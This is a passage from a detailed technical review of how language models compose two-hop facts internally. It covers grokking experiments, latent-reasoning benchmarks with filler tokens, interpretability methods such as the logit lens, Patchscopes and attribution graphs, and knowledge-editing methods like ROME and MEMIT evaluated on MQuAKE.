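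Random links rule out most educated guessing, because there are no nationalities or famous names to exploit. Each relation has about 200 facts, so a model that looked only at the second relation and picked one of its possible answers would be right about 0.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the single facts, which the model would see only on their own. They chained the other 95% into two-hop facts and added some of those to the training set as well. In one run, they included 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact in that 95%. The model exceeded 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of the same facts had not yet passed 9.2%. They kept training, and after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many, it answered the new combinations almost perfectly. This delay between fitting the training data and generalising is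 known as grokking.

To see what the model was doing in the meantime, Wang and colleagues replaced its layer 5 hidden state at the first relation with one from a question with a different first relation. This rarely changed the answer at the start of grokking but often did by the end, although the bridge entity was clearly visible in that state throughout. They conclude that the model first memorised the two-hop training questions as composite facts, linking each question directly to its answer, and only later began to use the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern earlier in training, after 3,000 steps, when the model already gave the answer a high probability although the bridge entity had not clearly formed.

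Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also found that the bridge entity could be present without being used. While their model was still memorising, they could read the right bridge entity from its hidden states 92% of the time, but the model could not yet answer new combinations. They therefore used a stricter test, moving a hidden state from one question into another. An equivalent test with real facts would move the state from "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" into "the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*". If the model then named Stevie Wonder's birthplace, the state would be working as "Stevie Wonder" in the new question. Moving states this way almost never worked during memorisation, but it worked in the middle layers once the model had learned to generalise.

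Wang and colleagues use storage to explain why a model that can already answer its training questions would switch from memorising to composing. To answer by memory, a model has to store all the single facts and all the two-hop facts in the training data. To answer by composition, it needs only the single facts, stored once in its lower layers and again in its upper layers for use as second hops. With 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts, memorising takes about 313,600 items and composing takes at most 80,000. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the method that stores less.

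This account predicts that the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts should matter more than the amount of data, and that is what they found. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. But each entity has 20 facts, 95% of which can take part in chains, so a single fact can lead to only about 19 two-hop facts. A ratio of 18 therefore means training on about 95% of all possible combinations, and even a ratio of 7.2 means training on 38%. Real text covers a far smaller share, since it rarely states facts such as who won a golf tournament in the year a particular novelist was born.

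The same reasoning may explain why the models failed with the invented couples. Each of the 450 demonstrated chains had two single facts and one two-hop fact. Memorising the two-hop answers would take 450 extra items, and composing them would take just as many, because the model would need a second copy of each birthplace. Composition would therefore save no storage, so training put little pressure on the models to compose. Balesni and colleagues mention the low ratio of two-hop to single facts as a limitation, but add that nobody knows whether the ratio is higher in ordinary pretraining text.

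*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether memorising and composing are such separate stages. It found that, at least for familiar facts, a model that had not yet grokked followed the same path through its layers as one that had. The paper concludes that grokking and learning to compose can each happen without the other. Its model reuses the same weights in several layers and Wang and colleagues' model does not, which may explain some of the difference in results.

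### Which combinations fail

Wang and colleagues also tested two-hop questions built entirely from the 5% of facts that the model had seen only on their own. Accuracy stayed at zero, even after two million training steps. This result doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing general, because it doesn't show which of the two hops caused the failure.

Ye and colleagues separated them. They called a fact "in-distribution" (I) if it also appeared in two-hop training questions and "out-of-distribution" (O) if the model had seen it only as a single fact. The model learns both kinds perfectly well as single facts. Combining them gives four test sets, with the first letter describing the first hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used the same sets in August 2026 and reported these results, including some for a modified, "looped" model:

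| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Also seen in two-hop questions | Also seen in two-hop questions | About 100% | 100% |
| Test-OI | Seen only on its own | Also seen in two-hop questions | Over 80%, but late | 97% |
| Test-IO | Also seen in two-hop questions | Seen only on its own | About 0% | 97% |
| Test-OO | Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | About 0% | 84% |

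(An appendix gives lower figures for the looped model, about 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO.)

The standard model can therefore use a new fact as the first hop but not as the second. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by keeping certain facts from ever appearing as the second hop of a training question. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts as second hops, although it could use them as first hops. The more often a fact had appeared as a second hop in training, the sooner the model could answer new questions that used it that way.

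The model finds the answer to a single-hop question in its lower layers, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this by blocking attention in layers 6 to 8, so that the position producing the answer could not look back at earlier positions. The model could still answer most single-hop questions, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The upper layers do the second lookup in a two-hop question, and they are trained to retrieve only facts that appear as second hops. A fact learned only on its own is stored in the lower layers, where the second lookup can't use it.

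They then tried a looped model (last column). Its top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so any fact the model stores for the first lookup is also available for the second. The improvement carried over to text based on Wikidata, where a GPT-style looped model scored 79% on Test-IO and 66% on Test-OO.

The pattern also fits the mixed results with fine-tuned models. The questions about invented couples amount to Test-OO, because each held-out marriage and birthplace appeared only as a single fact, and the models failed on them. The questions about Scala resemble Test-OI, because the invented fact comes first and the second is a real fact that ordinary text has probably used in many combinations. The models often answered these correctly. If this is right, models should fail on the untested reverse case, where a real fact is followed by an invented one. The link between the two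 kinds of experiment is only an inference, though, because models trained from scratch on three-token questions differ from Llama 3 in almost every respect, and their training data contains far more worked combinations than a language model's would.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four hops, and found that the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

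### Real facts that nobody combines

Greenblatt's test takes facts that models learned in ordinary training and combines them so oddly that a direct link between subject and answer is very unlikely. A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Tesla and radon each appear often in training text, but writers have little reason to mention them together.

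Most of his chains start with a question whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or how many seats a state has in the House of Representatives. That number then determines an element, a state by the order in which it joined the Union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or Miss America in the year 1900 plus that number. Longer chains add a question about the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born.

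Greenblatt kept the score from guessing below 5% by making sure that each kind of question, and each intermediate step, had many possible answers. He also checked that Claude Opus 4.5 knew the material. It got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. When models had to answer immediately, the scores were much lower:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
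|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Filler is meaningless text after the question, here the numbers from 1 to 300. For GPT-4, Greenblatt reports the best result among prompts with filler, prompts that repeat the question, and prompts that do neither.

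GPT-4's 3.9% on three hops is no better than guessing. Its 9.7% on two hops may be partly due to missing facts, because the single-hop check was run on Opus 4.5, not GPT-4. But Gemini 3 Pro's scores are far too high to come from guessing, and stored composite facts can't plausibly explain them. SOCRATES found that the best models of 2024 could use a year as a bridge only about 6% of the time. Many of Greenblatt's questions also go through a year and then require an addition, so newer models seem to have improved a great deal on this kind of question. Progress between models isn't steady, though, since Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

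The Gemini figures depend on Greenblatt having stopped the model from reasoning in text before it answered. He marked any visible reasoning as wrong and limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden steps. Removing the limit made no substantial difference. Gemini also scored at about chance on four-hop questions, which should have been easy for it with hidden reasoning. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

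Greenblatt's questions have other limits, some of which he acknowledges. They come from a small number of templates, and nearly all of them involve numbers, so they provide little evidence about bridges that are people or companies. A model may also have seen the questions in training if its data included web pages published after the test. For a companion set of questions, which ask models to add up facts, Greenblatt guarded against this by removing the data from his public code.

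Greenblatt's companion set tests adding recalled facts separately from using a sum to look up another fact, while his main test combines the two. Asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time in 128 attempts. The model can recall 92 and 76 side by side and then add them. Asked to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (82, which is lead), Opus 4.5 was wrong every time, and Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Here the model has to finish the sum before it can look up the element. Models were also better at adding several facts than at following a chain with the same number of steps, though Greenblatt had expected a bigger difference.

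Four hops may no longer be the limit, because Claude Opus 4.7 did well on longer chains in the *Think Fast* test. However, nobody seems to have reported how it does on Greenblatt's questions.

### Why meaningless tokens help

One reader of Greenblatt's post complained that its opening did not mention that the headline score of 60% was measured with filler. Greenblatt replied that he still considered this latent reasoning, since the model processes the question and the filler in a single run and the extra tokens are fixed and irrelevant. The model cannot write 86 in the filler, because the filler is a list of numbers the experimenter has already supplied.

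Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but not more layers. What a model works out at layer 20 on one filler token can affect only layers above 20 on later tokens. So if the second hop needs a fact stored in layers the model has already passed, filler can't help the model go back to it, whereas writing down the bridge entity would. Filler may help the model recall the facts more reliably or gather them earlier, which would leave more layers for combining them.

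Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested filler on open models, whose hidden states they could inspect. Their two-hop task asked, for example, for the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state (Chandigarh, so "h"). Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70% and that of Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%. These scores aren't comparable with Greenblatt's, because the second hop is spelling rather than a fact about the city, and there are few letters to guess from.

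Rows of dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help. Qwen 3 480B gained little from filler, improving only from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition.

The hidden states suggest that models use filler to spread out the same computation rather than to reason step by step. When DeepSeek V3 solved small systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, with or without filler, but filler spread them across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. When a model gave a wrong answer on a task that involved adding two recalled numbers, Brauer and colleagues could still find both numbers in the filler positions, but not their sum, so the model had recalled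 the facts and failed to combine them.

They also copied the stored states at the filler positions from one question into another, to check that the model was using them. The two questions added the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death. Before the copy, the first question's answer typically ranked 96th among the model's possible next tokens for the second question, and afterwards it ranked 11th. The model switched to that answer in 13% of cases. It was therefore using the filler states, but the second question was still in the prompt, and in most cases the copied states did not override it.

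## Looking inside the model for the intermediate fact

When a model answers "United States" to the question about Scarlett Johansson, a researcher who can read its hidden states needs to find out whether any state represents 1984 while the model processes the prompt, and whether the answer would change to "South Korea" if that state represented 1988 instead.

Finding 1984 in a hidden state does not show that the model used it. The lower layers add stored facts about a person whatever the question asks, so the year could be there alongside Johansson's nationality and films while the answer comes from a direct link. The small models that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch went through a stage in which the bridge entity was readable but unused. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that models do most of their reasoning in hidden states, but counts a readable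 state only as evidence of when information appears, unless an experiment also changes the state and the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

Failing to find 1984 isn't conclusive either, because a state may carry the year in a form that the reading method misses.

### A score for each hop

In their earlier paper on latent reasoning, Yang and colleagues built one measure for each hop. For the first, they used the logit lens, a method that takes a hidden state from a middle layer and passes it straight to the step that normally turns the last layer's state into next-token probabilities. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they read the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They call this the entity recall score:

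EntRec(e2, l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) W_U), read off at the first token of e2.

Here x_l is the state after layer l, LayerNorm rescales it, and W_U is the matrix that gives every possible token a score.

The score means little on its own, so they compared it with the score from an altered prompt. One alteration changes the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other changes the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second controls for the possibility that the model links the song to Wonder regardless of the word "singer". They then counted how often the original prompt gave Wonder the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

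For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Wonder makes the model treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score compares the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts, p2 and p1:

CnstScore = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2),

where H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. They pushed the hidden state very slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and checked whether the consistency score rose or fell.

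They ran both tests on TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds that they made from Wikidata, with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of prompts that passed at the best layer:

| Test | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

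Larger models recalled the bridge more reliably but were no better at using it. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow with model size. These models are from 2023, and newer families have narrowed the gap somewhat.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, against a baseline of 25%. That baseline assumes that each test succeeds half the time. The actual success rates were 71% and 64%, so both tests would succeed on up to 45% of prompts even if they were unrelated. The combined figure therefore adds almost nothing to the two separate ones. Yang and colleagues also report that for up to 23% of question types, the model uses the two-hop pathway on more than 80% of prompts. But their threshold for the combined test was 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which 12 of the 52 types passed in the largest model.

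The results by question type are more convincing than the averages. For questions that lead from a national anthem to a country and then to its president, 92% to 100% of prompts passed the first-hop test when the anthem changed, and 82% to 89% passed the second-hop test. The bridge in these questions is a country, the kind of bridge that models also handled best in SOCRATES.

The second-hop test intervenes on the model's internal state instead of only reading it. But it records only the direction of the change, so a tiny increase in consistency counts the same as one that transforms the answer. Yang and colleagues said explicitly that they were looking for a pathway that might not be the main influence on the output, and their results fit that modest claim. The bridge has some effect on many prompts, but this test can't measure how much it contributes compared with a direct link.

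### Where the bridge appears, and what re-running a state repairs

Biran and colleagues read hidden states with a different tool, Patchscopes, which makes the model describe its own state in words. They took the state at the end of "Imagine" in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and copied it into a second prompt, where it replaced a placeholder at the end of a list of names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and so on). If the model then continued with a description of John Lennon, the state encoded him.

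They applied this to questions that had passed their two shortcut filters, with between 172 and 656 questions for each model and outcome. They compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong although it knew both facts:

| Model | Bridge found, answer right | Bridge found, answer wrong | Mean first layer, right | Mean first layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
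| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In three of the six models, the bridge was about as easy to find when the model failed as when it succeeded. This seems inconsistent with the idea that finding the bridge explains a right answer. The bridge also tended to appear a little later in failures, though not in Llama 2 13B or Pythia 6.9B.

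The final answer became readable at the last token of the prompt, usually in the middle or upper layers. The bridge became readable in lower layers at the song's name, which is the order composition requires. At the last token itself, though, the answer sometimes came before the bridge. For correctly answered questions in Llama 3 70B, the answer first became readable there at layer 31 on average and the bridge at layer 35. The answer also came first in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B. These averages cover different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. But if the model carried Lennon to the end of the prompt and looked up his wife there, Lennon should become readable there before his wife.

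Biran and colleagues tested whether the last token depends on the song's name by blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time. Together with two ways of reading the model's internal states, this test detected relevant information passing to the last token in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. But a model that linked "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono would pass information along the same path, and blocking attention would disrupt that too.

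Tests that damage a state all have this weakness. Liu and colleagues add random noise to the head entity's name, save the resulting states, and insert them one at a time into a normal run. Their measure is the fall in the probability of the right answer,

IE = P_clean − P_patch.

A large fall shows that the state mattered, but not whether it mattered because it carried the bridge or something tied to the answer.

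Biran and colleagues' best-known experiment is back-patching. They recorded a hidden state from a higher layer, then reran the prompt and inserted the state at the same position in a lower layer, so that it passed through some layers a second time. If the model had failed because it identified Lennon only after the layers that hold facts about his marriage, this would give it another chance to retrieve those facts.

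At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token re-run. For Llama 3 70B, the figure was 57% at the song's name and 58% at the last token. This is good evidence that many failures come from the order of the layers, since the experiment adds no knowledge to the model.

The percentages are upper limits, though. A question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs with the source above the target. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical without a way to pick the pair in advance. The right answer was also already readable at the last token in 33% to 65% of the failures. In some of those cases, re-running a state may have changed which of two close candidates ranked first, rather than completed a lookup that the model had missed.

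### When no bridge appears

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both kinds of processing in one model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their prompts leave out wording like "the author of" that would push the model towards separate steps. They used only questions where the model could answer each step and the full question correctly. They then used the logit lens to find the rank of the intermediate value at every layer. Their measure is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the value is the top candidate, ½ if it is second, and so on.

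In 82% of cases, the best reciprocal rank of the intermediate value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the value was usually either absent or near the top. As noted earlier, there was a clear trace of the antonym but none of a film's director, and this held for nearly every question in the two tasks. Even similar tasks could differ. For example, adding 10 and doubling looked different inside the model from adding 100 and doubling.

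The intermediate value tends to be missing when one fixed vector takes the input close to the answer. Across tasks, its presence was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), and it often appeared even when the model answered incorrectly.

Whether the bridge appears to be absent depends on the tool used to look for it. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the bridge in early layers where the logit lens did not rank it among the top tokens. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their own analysis with a version of Patchscopes and saw broadly the same patterns, but the relationship with the fixed-vector measure weakened from r² = 0.65 to 0.30. Some of the questions they label direct may therefore involve a bridge that the logit lens does not detect.

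They also tested whether the intermediate value affects the answer, and the design is worth following in detail. Suppose the model is turning "hot" into the Spanish for its opposite, "frío". The experimenter takes a state from a different run, one that turns "big" into the German for its opposite, "klein", at the point where "small" is most visible. Inserting that state into the Spanish run could favour several answers. The table shows the average change in each answer's score for tasks of this kind:

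| Candidate answer | What it corresponds to | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| frío | The original answer | −0.95 |
| kalt | The original opposite, in German | −0.40 |
| pequeño | The new opposite, in Spanish | +0.20 |
| klein | The other run's own answer | +0.24 |

The rise for "pequeño" is the evidence for composition. That word appears in neither run's original answer, so the model can only have reached it by taking "small" from the inserted state and translating it into Spanish. But the rise for "klein" is just as large, so the state also carried either the finished German answer or the instruction to use German. The original answer lost far more than "pequeño" gained, which means much of the effect was disruption. The effects were smaller for products and the companies that make them, and smaller still on questions where no bridge had been visible.

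### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the closest look at a direct link and a two-step path within a single answer. It traces how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first traced a replacement model instead of the original. They trained it to use 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. A feature is active only rarely and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas. For one prompt, they worked out which features raise or lower which others and drew the result as an attribution graph. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

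In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital group together promote "Austin". The graph also includes a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning in this answer.

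To check the graph, they intervened in the real model:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital group mostly alone, and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the group that promotes capitals but left Texas mostly alone. Suppressing that group itself made the model give completions that weren't capitals.
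- Suppressing Texas and activating the features for California, which they had found in the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, made the model answer "Sacramento".

Together these show that the answer depends on the state and on the relation, which a bare association would not produce.

The method has serious limits, most of which Lindsey and colleagues set out themselves. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are ones where it worked. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, and the graph represents the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so the method can't explain why the model moved information about Texas to the end of the prompt. They regard the effects on the real model's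 output as the most important check, because those do not depend on the replacement being accurate.

One prompt in one model cannot show how common the arrangement is. Anthropic has released open tools for making such graphs and has used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### Texas becomes California

The swap from Texas to California is the most informative of these interventions, because each route predicts a particular answer:

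| Route | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bare association between Dallas and Austin | Austin | Austin |
| Stored composite fact about Dallas | Austin | Austin |
| Relation–answer shortcut | The state capital that the model finds likeliest | The same capital |
| Two bare associations in sequence | The city most associated with Texas | The city most associated with California, perhaps Los Angeles |
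| Composition | Austin | Sacramento |

The output "Sacramento" therefore shows that the model can reach its answer through the state, but the direct link may also have contributed. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so contributions from different routes accumulate, and the model's final scores reflect the total.

An invented example shows what this means for the swap. Suppose that the two-step route adds 3 to the log-odds in favour of the capital of whichever state is active, and that the direct link adds a fixed amount to Austin regardless. Consider only Austin and Sacramento:

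| | Weaker direct link | Stronger direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step route adds | 3 | 3 |
| Direct link adds | 2 | 4 |
| Log-odds of Austin before the swap | 5 | 7 |
| Probability of Austin before the swap | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Log-odds of Austin after the swap | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of Austin after the swap | 27% | 73% |

The two-step route is equally strong in both columns, but the top answer changes in only one. An experimenter who recorded only the top answer would conclude that the model whose answer changed was reasoning and the other was relying on memorisation, even though both models use both routes.

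The log-odds contain more information. If L₀ is the value before the swap and L₁ the value after it, then

two-step contribution = (L₀ − L₁) / 2, and direct contribution = (L₀ + L₁) / 2.

For the weaker link, the formula correctly gives (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 and (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. It assumes that California promotes Sacramento as strongly as Texas promotes Austin and that the swap removes Texas completely.

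Lindsey and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet those conditions, and it wasn't meant to. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which pushes the model harder than removing Texas would. Some replacements, which were not US states, needed a stronger push before the output changed. A push chosen to be strong enough can overcome a moderate direct link. The experiment therefore shows that the path through Texas exists and can determine the answer, but not how much of the normal probability of "Austin" comes through it.

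The routes probably add up within a question, in proportions that vary from one kind of question to another. Lindsey and colleagues saw several mechanisms at once in almost every prompt they studied. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, the model favoured "basketball" both because of features for Jordan and because the word "sport" promoted sports in general. Khandelwal and Pavlick's two groups might seem to suggest that a model uses one route or the other, but they measured how visible the bridge is, which would not reveal a direct link in a question that also has a clear bridge.

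### Answers that change only partly

When an experimenter swaps the bridge entity, the answer can follow the swap, stay the same, or change to something else. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) scores these three outcomes separately for models that write out their steps and find every fact in the prompt, with made-up words as the entities. This scoring is just as useful when the facts are stored in the weights, because counting every changed answer as a success would not separate swaps that redirect the model from swaps that damage its computation.

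The two can differ a lot. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes tests on models that do their intermediate work in a series of hidden vectors instead of words. Each input in a short sequence updates a running value, which acts as the bridge. The researchers replaced the state at one point with the state from a run that had a different running value:

| Point of the swap | Answer changed | Answer became the other run's |
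|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the hidden steps | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Hidden step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Hidden step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |

At step 2, about one answer in five changed to something that neither run implied. By step 5, only 0.5% of answers followed the swap, presumably because the model had already used the value. A swap made too late would look like evidence for a direct link.

The design is also ambiguous because the two runs shared their final input. The answer implied by the new running value is therefore also the other run's own answer, and the copied state could have carried either the value or the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick avoided this by taking the state from a run with a different second step. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) does something similar with geography puzzles in which the model has to work out the relation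 from examples. One alternative prompt pairs EPFL, a Swiss university, with 41, Switzerland's dialling code. If a state from that prompt makes a model that is answering with capitals give "Bern", the state must have carried Switzerland, because "Bern" was not the answer to that prompt.

The opposite control is to copy in a state that represents the same bridge entity, reached through different relations. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports this control in a model that reuses its layers, on chains of ten invented facts. The answer stayed correct in over 99.5% of cases when the copied part of the state represented the same entity. States for other entities steered the answer towards the chain they implied. So copying itself did little damage, and the state's effect depended on the entity it represented, however the model had reached it. Nobody seems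 to have reported the same control for a question like the Dallas one in a commercial model.

A swap is hardest to interpret when it produces a third answer, neither the original nor the expected one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests models that take images as well as text. Changing Denmark to Jamaica inside the model changed its answer from "CPH", Copenhagen's airport code, to "SIN", Singapore's, instead of "KIN", Kingston's. The swap may have removed Denmark without fully establishing Jamaica, so that the model fell back on a well-known airport, which would be a relation–answer shortcut. The model may also have kept part of the old chain in states that the swap did not reach, since changing the capital as well as the country controlled the answers better.

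This kind of damage is hard to avoid. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) measured how much each part of a model contributes to recalling the bridge and to producing the final answer. Some parts did mainly one job, but many did both, so altering a part to replace Texas as the bridge may also weaken the model's recall of capitals.

The bridge may not be a single entity either. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* reports that the middle layers activate several candidate bridges at once, such as a few possible countries of birth, and that these match a set of candidate answers in the last layers. On average, the activations of the candidate bridges explained at least half of the variance in those of the candidate answers, though this is a correlation. If the middle layers represent both Texas and, say, Oklahoma, replacing Texas with California leaves Oklahoma in place.

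If the model still gives "Austin" a 27% chance after the swap, there are at least three possible explanations. The direct link from Dallas to Austin may be producing it, information about Texas may remain in hidden states that the swap didn't change, or the model may favour Austin among state capitals. Repeating the test with Dallas replaced by a small Texas town that rarely appears in text alongside Austin would help distinguish these explanations. If the leftover probability fell to almost nothing, the direct link from Dallas would be the likely source. If it stayed at 27%, the swap was probably incomplete or the model was guessing.

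## Old answers that survive a knowledge edit

Swapping Texas for California inside a model affects only a single run. Knowledge editing makes such a change permanent by altering the weights, so the model should use the new fact wherever it is relevant. Developers want this because retraining a large model every time a government changes would cost too much. It also helps researchers study direct links, because they can edit one fact in a chain, ask the two-hop question again, and see whether the answer changes.

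A knowledge edit replaces a fact's object and keeps its subject and relation. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write this in *MQuAKE* as (s, r, o → o*), for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). If the model answers the edited single-hop questions correctly but still gives the old answer to the multi-hop question, that answer is stale.

### What ROME, MEMIT and MEND change

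ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one multilayer perceptron as a table of keys and values. The last step of the perceptron multiplies a vector k, the key, by a weight matrix W to get a value. In the prompt "Jack Dorsey is a citizen of", the key is the vector that the layer computes at the last token of the name, and the value is what the layer then adds about him. ROME finds a new value v* that makes the model complete the prompt with the new country, and changes W so that Dorsey's key k* produces it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the update as

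Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C summarises the keys that the layer computes on ordinary text. Rearranging the formula shows what the edit does to any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + a(k) × (v* − Wk*), where a(k) = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The factor a(k) is 1 for Dorsey's own key, k*, so the edit applies in full. It is close to 0 for keys unlike k*, so the citizenship the model recalls for other people barely changes. The edit therefore works only if the model computes something like k* in the edited layer whenever it needs Dorsey's citizenship.

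MEMIT, by the same group, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. MEND instead trains a small second network to turn the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use for the new fact into a weight change. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Ju and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5, MEMIT at layers 3 to 6, and MEND to the last three layers.

### Testing the consequences of an edit

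Earlier tests of knowledge editing checked whether a model gave the new fact when the question was reworded and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers should change as a result of the edit. For example, if an edit replaces Johnson with Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister.

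Each MQuAKE item is a chain of two to four Wikidata facts and a question about it, which ChatGPT worded in three ways. For the larger part of the test, Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall, then changed one to four of the facts to false ones. In one item, the creator of the film character WALL-E changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. The question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, so the answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing. A smaller part, MQuAKE-T, uses 1,868 real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. A model passes an item if it answers any of the three wordings correctly.

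For GPT-J, with each item's edits made separately, the results were:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Items with every single fact recalled | Multi-hop items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 100% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% |

Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the original questions although it knew every fact in them, so that is the fair baseline. Editing still reduced its accuracy by more than four fifths. On MQuAKE-T, which uses real-world changes in facts, the model recalled all the edited facts after editing with either ROME or MEMIT, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%.

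These scores show how many answers were wrong, but not what the wrong answers were. The edited model might have given the old answer, the bridge entity or something unrelated, and only the old answer suggests a direct link between subject and answer.

### Jack Dorsey becomes Latvian

One item in the 3,000-item subset starts from two facts, that Jack Dorsey is the chief executive of Twitter and that he is a citizen of the United States. (Dorsey left the post in November 2021, after GPT-J's training.) The edit makes him a citizen of Latvia. A model that has taken in the edit should then answer as follows:

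| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive officer of Twitter? | Jack Dorsey | Jack Dorsey |
| What is the country of citizenship of Jack Dorsey? | United States | Latvia |
| What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO? | United States | Latvia |

If the experimenter uses ROME at layer 5, the second question contains Dorsey's name, so layer 5 computes a key close to k* at the end of the name. This makes a(k) close to 1, and the model outputs "Latvia".

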